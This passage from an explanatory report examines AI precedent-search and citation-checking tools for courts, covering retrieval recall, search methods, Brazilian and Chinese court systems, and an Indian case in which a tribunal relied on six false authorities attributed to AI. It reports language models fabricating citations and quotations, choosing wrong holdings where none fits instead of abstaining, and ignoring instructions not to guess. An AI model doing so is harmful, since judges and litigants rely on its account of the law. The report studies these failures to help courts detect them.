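If the tool had found *Pell* and missed *Marsh*, its recall would also have been 75%, but the answer would have been right. Recall should therefore be reported with the share of questions for which the tool found everything the answer depends on. That share can be much lower. If an answer depends on four rulings and the tool has an independent 75% chance of finding each, it finds all four only 32% of the time (0.75⁴). To find all four nine times out of ten, it would need a recall of about 97%.

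A second search could expose the mistake. The judge might find *Pell* by rewording the question, but would have to guess which words the Supreme Court used. Searching Supreme Court judgments for the name "*Marsh v Dole*", newest first, is easier because a court that overrules a case nearly always names it. A citator is quicker still, since its entry for *Marsh* would list *Pell* as overruling it. A citator would also help if the tool's collection ended before *Pell*, because no second search in the same tool could then find the case.

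The citator's weakness is that the judge has to start from a case already in hand. Suppose the tool had missed *Osei* instead, and the landlord had given only three days' notice. If *Osei* and the other three rulings never cite one another, the citator entries for those three would not lead the judge to *Osei*, and the judge would have to search again to find it. The landlord's lawyer would probably have cited *Pell*, and the baker's lawyer *Osei*, but a party without a lawyer may not know that either case exists.

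### Why a search misses a ruling

**The controlling case may be missing from the tool's collection.** JudgeGPT's collection ends in 2024, and other collections have gaps by court as well as by date. *UK-PRBENCH* (Premasiri and Ranasinghe, 2026) built a test of legal search from 64,284 judgments in the UK National Archives and had to drop citations to cases that the archive did not hold. Its Supreme Court judgments begin in 2009, when that court opened, although many rulings of its predecessor, the House of Lords, still bind lower courts. In Canada, National Magazine's *AI tools for case law research keep getting better* reviews a free tool called A2AJ. It covers the Supreme Court of Canada back to 1877, but only 25 years of Federal Court cases. It also covers much of the case law of British Columbia, Nova Scotia and the Ontario Court of Appeal. The magazine does not list Alberta's Court of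 Appeal, so an Alberta judge might get a good set of Ontario rulings that are not binding in Alberta. If the tool showed the courts and dates it covers beside each answer, the judge would at least know when to look elsewhere.

The software cuts judgments into passages, and a passage from the middle of a judgment may not name the parties, the court or even the subject. In *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025) measured how often a search returns text from the wrong document. With 362 non-disclosure agreements cut into passages of 500 characters, the rate was over 95%. Such agreements are almost identical apart from names and dates, so the rate for court rulings is probably much lower, though judges also copy standard paragraphs from one judgment to the next.

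Their simple remedy is to have a language model write a summary of about 150 characters for each document, which the software attaches to every passage from that document. A passage in *Marsh v Dole* that reads "the respondent's omission is fatal to his defence" would then carry a label such as "High Court, shop lease, lockout without notice". This greatly reduced the number of passages retrieved from the wrong documents, and all-purpose summaries worked better than ones that legal experts had helped to design. *StrucChunk* (2026) calls the way software divides a text the dominant factor in retrieval quality, at least for legal texts with nested sections.

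**The controlling case ranks just below the limit.** CanLII Search+, another free Canadian tool, re-ranks only the top 25 cases by relevance, so a case in 26th place doesn't move up however relevant it is. Premasiri and Ranasinghe's results give some idea of how often a limit excludes the right text. In their test, the best model without special training placed the right paragraph in the top 10 for 68% of queries and in the top 50 for 81%, so a tool that kept ten paragraphs instead of fifty would have missed the right one in a further 13% of queries.

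**The ranking ignores which court decided each case.** A trial judge may see ten rulings by other trial judges listed above the one High Court ruling that binds. *Legal-R1* (2026) describes a system for Chinese law that corrects for this by scoring each precedent by the level of its court: 1.1 for 195 cases at the top, 1.05 for 3,731 in the middle and 1.0 for the other 49,351. If the software multiplies these scores by relevance, a top-court ruling still ranks below any low-court ruling whose relevance score is more than 10% higher. That may suit a country where most precedents are only persuasive, but the adjustment is too small for a judge who must follow the higher court.

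Courts at the same level can also bind different judges, as the High Courts in Karachi and Lahore do, so level alone doesn't determine whom a ruling binds. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) instead defines a potentially binding precedent by the relation between the court that gave it and the court now deciding. A UK Supreme Court ruling can bind the High Court, but never the reverse. Given the judge's court, software can apply this as a simple filter. Exceptions are harder to handle, such as a ruling that has been overruled or one that may have no force because the court that gave it disregarded a binding precedent.

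### Keyword search and search by meaning

*Pell* ranked too low because the judge and the Supreme Court used different words. Search by meaning is meant to solve this. It uses a model that turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and is trained to give similar lists to passages with similar meanings. The software converts the judge's question in the same way and returns the passages whose lists are closest to the question's.

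Real lists have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. A model might turn "the landlord changed the locks" into (0.8, 0.6), "exclusion from the premises" into (0.6, 0.8) and "the tenant paid on time" into (−0.6, 0.8). Each list, treated as a vector, has length 1, so multiplying the numbers in the same position and adding the results gives the cosine, the usual measure of closeness. The first two phrases have a cosine of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, although the only word they share is "the". The first and third have a cosine of 0.

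An embedding model may place opposite rules, such as "notice must be in writing" and "notice need not be in writing", close together because they concern the same subject. Keyword search has an advantage over embedding search when the exact words matter, as with a section number or the name of a case.

Test results differ on whether keyword or embedding search works better. Tao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Rules Learn*, searched 55,192 Chinese documents for cases similar to a described dispute. The keyword formula BM25 found 38% of the relevant cases in its top 50 results, while three embedding models found between 19% and 31%. The best of those models overtook BM25 only in much longer lists, finding 84% against 77% in the top 1,000, which doesn't help a judge who reads only ten results. For questions about Korean statutes, *Beyond Case Law* (2026) found that embeddings consistently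 beat BM25, and it points to a large mismatch between the wording of the questions and that of the statutes. A judge's question probably falls between the two, closer to legal language than a layperson's but much shorter than a full account of a dispute.

Small technical choices can matter as much as the choice between the two methods. In *A Study of Prior Case Retrieval Using Lexical, Semantic, and Rhetorical Role*, Sha, Sivanesan and colleagues (2026) searched 1,727 Indian judgments for the cases cited in 237 others. In the top 10 results, BM25 found 22% of the cited cases, while TF-IDF, an older keyword formula that also gives rare words more weight, found 57%. The researchers removed common English words such as "the" for TF-IDF but describe no such step for BM25, which may explain part of the gap. Their most elaborate system, which uses a language model trained on Indian legal texts,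 scored 0.61 on a measure of how near the top the first relevant case appears, compared with 0.74 for TF-IDF. Two of their other rankers scored up to 0.97 on in-house data but as little as 0.14 on the official test, so a court has good reason not to rely on a vendor's internal figures.

| Test | Search method | Recall in top 10 | Recall in top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian judgments, 1,727 candidates | Keywords (BM25) | 22% | 35% |
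| Indian judgments, 1,727 candidates | Keywords (TF-IDF) | 57% | 74% |
| Chinese cases, 55,192 candidates | Keywords (BM25) | not reported | 38% |
| Chinese cases, 55,192 candidates | Best embedding model | not reported | 31% |
| UK paragraphs, 8,739 candidates | Best embedding model, no special training | 68% | 81% |
| UK paragraphs, 8,739 candidates | Best embedding model, trained on UK citations | 83% | 93% |

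The rows for different countries aren't comparable, because the tasks and the numbers of candidates differ. In the UK test, the query was a paragraph from a judgment with the citation hidden, and the model had to find the cited paragraph. Training on other UK citations greatly improved some models but made others much worse, including one that went from ranking the right paragraph first in 36% of queries to 3%. All three tests count a case as correct if a later judgment cited it or if it resembles the dispute, whether or not it is binding, so they don't measure how often a search finds the controlling case. Premasiri and Ranasinghe also note that paragraphs nobody cited may be relevant.

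Many systems search by both meaning and keyword, then merge the two lists. A common formula gives each ruling 1/(60 + rank) points from each list and adds them up. Suppose *Pell* comes 2nd by meaning but 90th by keyword. It gets 1/62 + 1/150, or about 0.023. A ruling that comes 20th in both lists gets 0.025, so it ranks higher. Merging therefore favours rulings that rank moderately well in both lists, and it can push a ruling far down if it ranks well in only one. *Beyond Case Law* found no consistent benefit from merging.

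A language model can also add synonyms and legal terms to the question before a keyword search. In Tao and colleagues' test, the best version of this raised recall from 77% to 82% in the top 1,000 results, but only from 38% to 40% in the top 50. A judge who runs a second search in different words may therefore not find everything the first one missed.

### Whether a model can replace the citator

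Neither kind of search can detect whether a ruling is still good law. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a tool whose developers decided against searching all state and federal case law for this reason. The paper cites an estimate that appeal courts reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions, and it calls automatic detection of overturned cases an unsolved problem. The tool instead searches past briefs and internal documents, including alerts about overturned cases.

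Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested whether language models could do one part of a citator's work, identifying which earlier cases an opinion overruled. They gave five models the full text of 236 US Supreme Court opinions that expressly overruled earlier ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a complete and correct answer 73% of the time and GPT-5 71%. Some answers were only partly right. For example, one response named only one of the two cases that *Payne v. Tennessee* overruled. GPT-5 did far better on opinions since 1954 (82%) than on those before 1882 (35%).

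These models are more than a year old, and current ones probably do better. But the test was easier than a judge's situation, because the models were given the overruling opinion. A tool that has missed *Pell* has no basis for concluding that *Marsh* is no longer good law. For now, a separate citator with its own collection is the safer check.

### What models do when the right authority is missing

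If a search fails, the model could still protect the judge by reporting that none of the retrieved rulings answers the question. *Commit or Abstain?* tests this most directly. It removed the correct holding from 1,670 questions, and ordinary language models still picked one of the remaining holdings 38% to 86% of the time.

The substitutes were hard to spot because the study replaced each missing holding with the most similarly worded holding from another question, up to a set limit. One question quotes a court that refused to introduce a remedy with hindsight, citing *In re Bernal*. The substitute concerned remedies sought too late, and all six ordinary models chose it. The study also tested four decision models (Jev and three others of its kind), and three of the four correctly answered "none of these" on this question. Overall, though, the decision models picked a wrong holding in 30%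 to 61% of the questions that had no right one.

Using two models together worked better. The study accepted an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate of the ordinary models, only if a decision model called pplx-decider chose the same option, and sent every other question to a person. On 3,720 questions, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4%, and the share of correct answers barely changed. Needless reviews, where the right holding had been available, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Per 1,000 questions, that is 90 fewer wrong citations and 97 more needless reviews, which is worthwhile for a court if a wrong citation does even slightly more harm than a needless review. The right holding was missing from 31% of the test questions, so the trade-off would be worse for a tool whose searches seldom fail.

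The study ran its models at low reasoning settings, so they might do better with more time to reason, although it cites other research in which extra reasoning training made models worse at abstaining. The study also gave its models a fixed list of options, while a precedent tool has to judge whether a set of passages answers an open question. It did not test overruled cases or cases from the wrong jurisdiction. Even a model that always abstained when nothing fitted would have answered in the baker's case, because *Marsh v Dole* fits the question exactly.

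### Brazil: matching appeals to existing precedents

Brazil's top courts have narrowed the search by using software to match an appeal to a list of legal questions. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes these systems. The article shares its name with the Pakistani tool but covers Brazil, China and the United States. Ferrari is a Brazilian federal judge who helped draft the country's rules on AI in courts, so the account of Brazil is well informed but not independent.

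The Supreme Court introduced VICTOR in 2019. The court hears certain constitutional appeals only if the question matters beyond the parties, and it sorts such questions into numbered themes. VICTOR converts scanned documents into text and indicates whether an appeal may belong to one of 28 themes for which the court had enough past cases to train the system. If it can't classify an appeal, it returns "inconclusive". A civil servant always makes the final decision.

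Athos does related work at the Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for non-constitutional matters. When many appeals raise the same question, the court can decide it once and state the answer as a thesis. Athos groups appeals that raise similar questions, which helps the court choose which questions to settle next. According to the law firm BMA, it also identifies incoming appeals that raise a question the court has already settled or agreed to consider. The court decided 39 of these questions, known as repetitive themes, in the first half of 2026, and BMA (2026) notes that the resulting theses bind judges and courts in similar cases. MPMG's *Conexão Ceaf* (2026), a February bulletin from prosecutors in Minas Gerais, credits Athos with some of its data, so the tool was still in use that year.

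Even when an AI tool finds the precedent, Article 489 of Brazil's Civil Procedure Code requires a judge who applies it to identify the grounds that decided it and show that the present case fits them. A judge who declines to follow a precedent that a party has raised must show that the case is different or that the precedent no longer holds. These requirements give some protection against a wrong match, because a judge who has to explain why the case fits may notice that it doesn't. *O dever de fundamentação e o uso de inteligência artificial*, an article in the Superior Court of Justice's journal, proposes minimum rules to keep decisions made with AI compatible with the duty to give reasons.

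Ferrari and colleagues report that the Superior Court of Justice used Athos in 40% of the new recurring questions it recognised in 2020 and 2021. By mid-2021, more than 350,000 cases had ended in the lower courts without reaching the Superior Court. They credit Athos with contributing to this and cite *Projeto Athos* (2022), a University of Brasília case study, which found that government appeals fell by 11.2% in a year. Without a comparison group, these figures don't show how much of the effect came from the software and how much from the binding theses, which, however the court had found them, would discourage hopeless appeals. The figures also don't show what share of appeals Athos matches correctly.

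### China: a duty to search for similar cases

Rules that China's Supreme People's Court issued in 2020 require judges to search for similar cases in some circumstances, such as when the law on a point is unsettled or when the case is going to their court's adjudication committee. Judges must take the Supreme People's Court's selected "guiding cases" as a guide, while other similar cases are for reference only.

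The software, called the Same Type Case Reference system, dates from 2015. A judge uploads a complaint or a hearing record and gets back comparable cases from a database of past judgments. Depending on the province, the system can also provide statistics on how earlier cases ended, an expected sentence or a draft judgment. Ferrari and colleagues describe its purpose as "making prior cases binding on subsequent courts", which goes further than the 2020 rules. The pressure on a judge may come less from the legal status of the cases than from the accompanying accountability rules, which require judges to decide consistently with earlier cases.

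FaXin, a national model that the Supreme People's Court introduced in 2024, adds to that pressure. Ferrari and colleagues report that it alerts supervisors whenever a judge's decision differs from its recommendation, and that the record counts in the judge's performance review. The parties see the judgment but not the data behind the recommendation. This account relies on other scholars' work, mainly a forthcoming manuscript, and doesn't establish how often supervisors act on the alerts. If this account is accurate, a judge who uses a binding ruling that the software missed has to justify doing so, but one who follows the software's incomplete answer does not. The software could well miss such rulings. China's public database holds about 160 million documents, but courts have not published all of their judgments.

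### Consistency and reliance on the same few rulings

The argument for these systems is that people in the same position should get the same answer, and overworked judges can't ensure this by hand. Each Brazilian judge closes more than 2,000 cases a year, or about 8.6 final rulings per working day. At that pace, a judge without a ranked list will often do a quick search or none, so two tenants with identical claims may get different results because only one judge knew about *Pell*. A tool that showed *Pell* to both judges would make the law more equal and probably avoid an appeal. It is good for all trial judges to rely on the same ruling when it binds them all.

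When no single ruling settles a question, a precedent tool can hide disagreement between judges. Suppose one High Court judge has read *Marsh v Dole* narrowly and another has read it literally, and neither reading binds trial judges. Judges who search in their own ways will find one or the other, some will disagree, and an appeal court will eventually have to choose. If a tool always ranks the literal reading first, most judges may never see the narrow one, and the disagreement that would have prompted an appeal doesn't arise. Later judgments then cite the literal reading more often, which can push it further up the ranking in any system that learns from past citations. Ferrari and colleagues raise a similar concern about FaXin, whose recommendations influence the judgments that later become its training data. None of the studies here measures whether judges with a precedent tool cite fewer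 different rulings than judges without one, though a court could check this from its own published judgments.

A shared tool also repeats its mistakes. If its search misses *Pell* for one judge, it will do so for every judge who asks about lockouts in similar words, and their judgments will all be wrong in the same way. If the judges researched separately, at least some would probably find *Pell*, and the conflicting results would give the losing parties a reason to appeal.

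## Checking that a cited ruling exists and contains the quoted words

After a tool cites rulings, someone in chambers has to check that each one exists and contains the words attributed to it. This takes no legal judgment, so a clerk or an intern can do it. The check has four steps, and a court that stops after the first, looking up the citation numbers, will miss many false authorities. In a recent Indian case, that step alone would have missed three of six.

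### The four steps

Suppose a tool gives the judge in the baker's case a citation for *Marsh v Dole*, volume 12 of the High Court Reports, page 340, and quotes paragraph 31: "notice under this section must be in writing".

The clerk first looks up volume 12, page 340 in an official source, such as the court's website, the official law reports or a database that reproduces them. If no ruling begins there, the citation may be fabricated or mistyped, or the source may lack the ruling.

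If there is a ruling on that page, the clerk compares its name, court and date with the citation. This catches a real citation number attached to the wrong case. Small differences are normal. For example, a database may list "Fraternal Order of Police Lodge No. 89" where a brief has "FOP Lodge No. 89".

Next, the clerk opens paragraph 31. The judgment may have only 24 paragraphs, or paragraph 31 may be about costs.

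Finally, the clerk checks the quotation. The quickest way is to search the whole judgment for a distinctive run of five or six words from it. If they appear in a different paragraph from the one cited, the quotation is real and only the pinpoint citation is wrong. If they don't appear, a second run is worth trying, because a scanning error or a line break can make the first search fail. The clerk then compares the passage with the quotation word for word, since one word can change the rule. For example, if the High Court wrote "should be in writing" and the tool quotes "must be in writing", the misquotation presents advice as a condition.

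Ordinary text search can do most of the work of checking that a ruling contains the quoted words. *Phantom Precedents*, an article on the Indian legal blog Law and Other Things, proposes building such a text match into the courts' electronic filing system and notes that it needs no language model.

Passing all four steps shows only that the words are there, not that they are the holding.

### Six false authorities in an Indian insolvency case

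The Supreme Court of India's *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), decided on 2 July, examines six false authorities one by one. The bank had lent money to a utilities company, and Essel Infraprojects had guaranteed the loans. When the borrower defaulted, the bank asked the National Company Law Tribunal in Mumbai to open insolvency proceedings against the guarantor, and the tribunal did so in August 2024. Pooja Ramesh Singh, a suspended director of the guarantor, appealed, arguing that a restructuring had moved the guarantor's liabilities to another company and that a renewed loan letter no longer mentioned the guarantee. The appellate tribunal dismissed her appeal in September 2025 in a judgment that listed six rulings the first tribunal had relied on.

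In the Supreme Court, her lawyer argued that the authorities were fake. Nobody disputed this, and the judges looked up each one themselves.

| Authority as the tribunal cited it | What the Supreme Court found | First step that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| *ICICI Bank v Urban Infrastructure Real Estate*, (2019) 16 SCC 528 | No such citation | Looking up the citation |
| *V.S. Dempo v Reliance Communications*, (2021) 10 SCC 176 | No such citation | Looking up the citation |
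| *Sarbjit Singh v Union Bank of India*, (2022) 7 SCC 464 | No such citation | Looking up the citation |
| *State Bank of India v Shree Ram Urban Infrastructure*, 2020 SCC OnLine SC 341 | The number belongs to *M. Subramaniam v S. Janaki*, and the paragraph does not exist | Matching the name |
| *Everest Kento Cylinders v Union of India*, (2015) 2 SCC 1 | Correct citation, but the paragraph does not exist | Opening the paragraph or comparing the words |
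| *Canara Bank v N.G. Subbaraya Setty*, (2018) 16 SCC 228 | Correct citation, but the paragraph does not exist | Opening the paragraph or comparing the words |

A lookup by number alone would have found a ruling for each of the last three citations. Matching the names as well would have ruled out *State Bank of India*, but only opening the judgments would have revealed the problems with the other two, *Everest Kento* and *Canara Bank*. Even the lookup by number would have helped, because almost anyone who saw three of the six citations fail would have checked the rest more closely. If the tribunal had relied only on *Everest Kento* and *Canara Bank*, checking that the rulings existed would have found no problem with either.

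Other courts have also seen real cases cited with invented text. Law and Other Things describes a Delhi High Court case from September 2025 in which the citation was authentic but the cited paragraphs were not in the judgment. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) reproduces an American filing that cites *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* correctly but quotes two sentences about lawyers' duty to supervise that are not in the opinion. The sentences sound right because they resemble what the court said elsewhere in the same litigation.

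The bank said in an affidavit that its lawyers had not cited the six authorities and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. If so, neither side had a chance to check them before the ruling. The judgment attributes the false material to AI but does not identify the tool. The appellate tribunal then repeated all six, with full citations that anyone could have looked up. Almost two years after the original order, the Supreme Court of India set both rulings aside and sent the case back to the first tribunal.

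Because of the appellate tribunal's mistake, someone who searches the web for *Sarbjit Singh v Union Bank of India* may now find a genuine appellate judgment that cites it. A mention in another document, even a court's, doesn't prove that a ruling exists, so the clerk needs to see the ruling itself.

Lack of time is the main obstacle to checking citations. Law and Other Things cites a study of more than 1,700 Indian district courts in which the median workload was 4,270 cases per judge per year, and calculates that this leaves 14 to 17 minutes for each case on a hearing day. At two minutes per citation, checking six authorities would take 12 of those minutes. A judge with that workload needs either staff to do the check or software to do part of it.

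### How often models fabricate citations

Liu and colleagues measured fabrication rates of about 25% for early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release and 6.57% for GPT-5.1. They tested eight models, each the default in the free version of ChatGPT when it was current: two releases of GPT-3.5, four of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. To write the 92 prompts, the researchers took court filings known to contain fabricated citations and wrote requests that could have produced them. One prompt asks for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation against waiving a plaintiff's court fees, supplies the plaintiff's arguments and tells the model to cite relevant cases. The study does not mention a search tool in this experiment, so the rates better indicate what a litigant would get from a free chatbot than what a judge would get from a tool that searches case law.

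Even a low fabrication rate per citation adds up over a document. If fabrications are independent of one another, a document with 30 citations has a 31% chance of containing at least one at the GPT-4o rate (1 − 0.9877³⁰) and an 87% chance at the GPT-5.1 rate. Fabrications are probably not independent, because a model that lacks the law on a subject is likely to invent several cases at once. Fewer documents would then be affected, with more fabrications in each, but the average would stay at about 0.4 per document for GPT-4o and 2 for GPT-5.1.

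Newer models in the study also made checking slower. They put more citations in each document and chose less famous cases. The median case cited by the GPT-3.5 models had more than 500 later citations, compared with 105 for one GPT-4o release. A clerk may recognise a landmark case at once but will have to look up an obscure one.

The best evidence on current models concerns statutes. *NitiBench+* (2026), a November test of 33 models on Thai law, counted a citation as invented if the law was not in the statute book or had no such section. Without a search tool, Claude Fable 5.2 invented one section out of 4,940 and Gemini 4 Argon one out of 3,692. GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each invented 0.2% of their citations. Weaker models did far worse. GLM 5.3 Flash invented 14.9%, and a version with extra legal training still invented 11.1%. When a search tool was available, the rate depended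 on whether the model used it. All 13 proprietary models were at or near zero, while several small models that rarely or never searched invented around a fifth of their citations. A court can reasonably require a vendor to make the search compulsory.

Models may know rulings less well than statutes. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025. Its annotators marked 66.9% of references to precedents as hallucinated but only 14.8% of references to laws, a ratio of about 4.5 to 1. If the same ratio held for the models in the Thai test, Claude Fable 5.2 would invent about one precedent in 1,100 and GPT-6.1 Terra nearly one in 100. At GPT-6.1 Terra's rate, a document with 30 citations would have roughly a one in four chance of containing a fabrication. This is a guess, since the ratio may not hold for newer models or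 another country's law, but it suggests that courts still need to check citations.

As AI tools fabricate fewer citations, checking that a citation exists catches a smaller share of their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) classified 5,140 citations of legal norms made by 15 models. Only 1.6% of the cited norms did not exist, but another 45.2% existed but did not support the claim. Checking only that each norm existed would have caught about one error in 29.

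Models often still guess at citations when told not to. Chen and colleagues told three open models to say so if they were not certain of a citation. The share of failed answers that named a specific authority fell from 100% to 63% for one model and from 90% to 70% for another, and barely changed for the third. None of the three got better at giving the right citation. An instruction like JudgeGPT's built-in one, to cite only the cases supplied, may therefore work well with one model and poorly with its replacement.

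### What automated checkers catch

An automated checker reads a draft, looks up its citations and flags the ones that seem wrong. The simplest checkers only query a database. More complex ones use a language model as an agent, meaning the model decides what to look up next.

To test such agents, Liu and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from American appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 statements of holdings written by language models. Of the 4,499 citations in the full set, 1,107 contain one of five kinds of error. GPT-5 checked each test excerpt in up to 30 steps. It could look up citations in CourtListener, search within opinions and search the web, and it kept notes on which points were correct, false or unresolved. The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Opus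 4.8.

| Error | Example from the test | Found by GPT-5 | Found by Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | A volume and page that match no case | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched name | "Boone v. Vinson" with the number of *Cinel v. Connick* | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong pinpoint citation | Page 511 instead of page 514 | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | "resides within those exclusions" instead of "falls within those carve-outs" | 95.2% | 71.7% |
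| Misrepresented content | "These rules" changed to "any private policies" | 83.2% | 66.4% |

Overall, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors. That is its recall, and it says nothing about false alarms. The study also gives an F1 score of 55.0%, which combines recall (R) with precision (P), the share of flags that are correct:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The score is pulled towards the lower of the two. Solving for precision gives

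P = F1 × R / (2R − F1) = 0.550 × 0.844 / (1.688 − 0.550) ≈ 0.41

The study reports a precision of 40.8% for GPT-5, so about six in ten of its flags were false alarms. For comparison, a checker that flagged every citation would have a recall of 100%, a precision of about 25% and an F1 score of about 40%. Claude Code found only 62.8% of the errors, but 76.1% of its flags were correct, and its F1 score of 68.8% was the best in the study.

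In most chambers, false alarms would make up a larger share of the flags than they did in the test, where about a quarter of the citations were false. If only one in 20 were false and each checker flagged genuine citations as often as before, then by a rough calculation about 10% of GPT-5's flags and a third of Claude Code's would be correct. A clerk who finds nine false alarms for every real error may soon stop taking the flags seriously. Both models have since had stronger successors, so a court should measure these rates again on the product it is considering.

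Length is another difficulty. GPT-5 reached its limit of 30 steps on 29.5% of the excerpts, although the median excerpt had only two citations. The longest brief that the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations.

Wrong pinpoint citations were the hardest error for both agents. In an earlier version of the study, GPT-5 found only 18.2% of them. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson attribute this to missing information rather than the model, because free databases often omit the official page numbers. Verma's results suggest this is only part of the reason. Verma gave 14 model configurations the text of the cited page, so they had nothing to look up, and asked whether it supported the statement. When Verma substituted an unrelated case, the models detected the error 93% to 100% of the time. When the case was right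 and only the page was wrong, they detected it 37% to 61% of the time in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

The models tended to accept a page because it was on the right subject. Legal analysts agreed with the test's labels only 84% to 88% of the time, so some of the "wrong" pages may have supported the statement, but too few to explain most of the misses. Verma also found a trade-off between misses and false alarms. On court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged only 4.1% of valid citations but found just 36.5% of the wrong pages, while GPT-4o found 60.6% of the wrong pages but wrongly flagged more than a third of the valid citations.

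Invented paragraphs like those in the Indian case are also hard to detect, because the checker has to notice that the ruling doesn't contain them. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave seven models the full text of New York appeal rulings together with claims about them. On average, the models accepted 4.3% of the claims that the ruling contradicted and 15.4% of those it didn't address. The best model accepted 3.7% of the second kind. Some of the hardest claims were accurate statements of the law that didn't appear in the ruling. An invented paragraph may well also state the law accurately, so searching the ruling's text is a safer way to check a quotation than asking a model.

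Asking a chatbot to check a citation from memory is a much weaker check than looking it up in a database. Chen and colleagues altered volume numbers, page numbers and the names of law reports in passages of legal analysis, then asked 21 models to find and correct the errors without a database. Twenty scored between 41 and 59 out of 100. The other, which had special legal training, scored 76.

A sensible approach is to have ordinary software look up the citations, match the names and search for the quotations, and to use a language model only for what is left. A person then only has to review the flagged items and judge whether a passage supports the point.

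### Free tools and paywalled law reports

The main free tool for checking American cases is the citation lookup on CourtListener, which the non-profit Free Law Project runs. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, explains that the web page checks one citation at a time, so pasting in a whole paragraph returns a result only for the first. Developers can check an entire brief at once through a separate interface, which compares its citations with more than 18 million on file. There is also a connector that lets AI assistants look up cases in CourtListener while they answer. None of these tools shows whether a case supports the point or is still good law, though the project is building a free citator.

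A failed lookup is weaker evidence of fabrication than it seems. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 distinct citations from appeal briefs, and CourtListener could not find 2,854 of them, or about 10%. Most of these were numbers that Westlaw and Lexis assign to rulings in their own databases. Suppose a tool produces 1,000 citations, 1.23% of them fabricated, and CourtListener lacks 10% of the genuine ones. About 111 lookups will fail, and only 12 of those citations will be fabricated. At GPT-5.1's fabrication rate of 6.57%, about two in five failures would be fabrications. The fabricated share could be higher if AI tools cite fewer unpublished rulings than lawyers do.

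Automated checkers handle these gaps unevenly. The researchers' test included 132 genuine citations that a CourtListener search did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 87 of them as false, GPT-5 flagged 33 and Claude Code 14. GPT-5 confirmed 40 by other routes, such as finding a federal court document that quoted the same citation. Such a document is reasonable evidence that a ruling from 2006 exists, because the ruling predates chatbots. It is much weaker evidence for a recent ruling, because a court can repeat a false citation, as the appellate tribunal did with the six false authorities.

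Paywalls cause many of the gaps. American rulings are in the public domain, but the federal courts' own system charges by the page, and commercial databases can charge up to $100 for a single search. Page numbers are also a problem because they often come from the publishers' printed volumes. About a fifth of the opinions the checkers retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. Most judges can fill these gaps with a commercial subscription, but parties without a lawyer and free checkers usually can't.

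Courts can avoid the page problem by numbering their own rulings and paragraphs. The Indian judgment is numbered 2026 INSC 668 whoever publishes it, and its list of false authorities is in paragraph 15 of every copy. Canada also has CanLII, a free database that covers all its courts and is generally complete for rulings since 2001. An Ontario tribunal has said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". Liu and colleagues note that CanLII does not allow automated access, so the search has to be manual.

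Some lookups fail because of a typing error in the citation. While checking the old briefs, the agents found more than ten mistakes that the lawyers had made themselves, including a citation to volume 216 of a law report that should have been volume 276. When a lookup fails, a clerk should search by the parties' names, then by court and date, and then in a commercial database. If nobody in chambers can open the ruling after that, the judge should leave it out of the judgment.

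## Handling false authorities in the parties' filings

A judge who never uses a precedent tool can still rely on an invented ruling, because the parties use AI. If a party files a brief with a fabricated citation, the judge, a clerk or a tool that summarises the filings may copy it into a memo or a draft order.

### Why courts have trusted lawyers' citations

Judges in common-law countries have traditionally taken most of the citations in a lawyer's brief on trust. Lawyers owe the court a duty of honesty and are responsible for whatever they sign, and the other side has a strong incentive to look up the cases cited against it. Inventing a convincing ruling also used to take more work than finding a real one, so when a cited case couldn't be found, the cause was usually a typing error. Clerks read the important rulings to see what they decided and seldom had to wonder whether the rulings existed.

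AI has made it effortless to invent authorities, and the other side can't always catch them. A party without a lawyer may have no access to a legal database, and both sides may be relying on similar AI tools. Amir (2026) reports in *This case presents the Court with an unusual scenario* that a judge removed lawyers after finding that both sides were using AI to argue.

If a judge decides 30 motions a month, each with two briefs of 15 citations, looking up all 900 citations at two minutes each would take 30 hours. Looking up only the rulings that the judge intends to rely on, perhaps four per motion, would take four hours. These checks are enough to keep non-existent rulings out of the judgment, though they won't reveal every brief that contains one. Random spot checks work well only on briefs with many invented citations. Checking four of a brief's 15 citations will find at least one invented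 ruling about 95% of the time if seven are invented, but only 27% of the time if one is.

A false citation also creates work after someone finds it. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Transcript of judgment re contempt M00DD215* (2026), an English court held a separate hearing about three documents in an appeal over a small claim for the return of goods. The appellant's former solicitors had filed the documents with incorrect citations, and the court suspected that AI had written them.

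A tool that summarises filings can make a false authority harder to spot. Suppose the landlord's brief in the baker's case cites *Crane v Whitby*, which doesn't exist, for the rule that a phone call is enough notice. An accurate summary of the brief will include *Crane*, so a test that compares the summary with the brief will show no error. JudgeGPT's standing instruction to cite only the cases supplied to it wouldn't help either, because a judge who pastes in the brief has supplied *Crane*. If the summary leaves out the words "the landlord argues that", the judge may think the tool found *Crane*. A safer tool would name the party that cited each ruling and mark every ruling that it couldn't match to an official source.

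### From *Mata v. Avianca* to a court's own order

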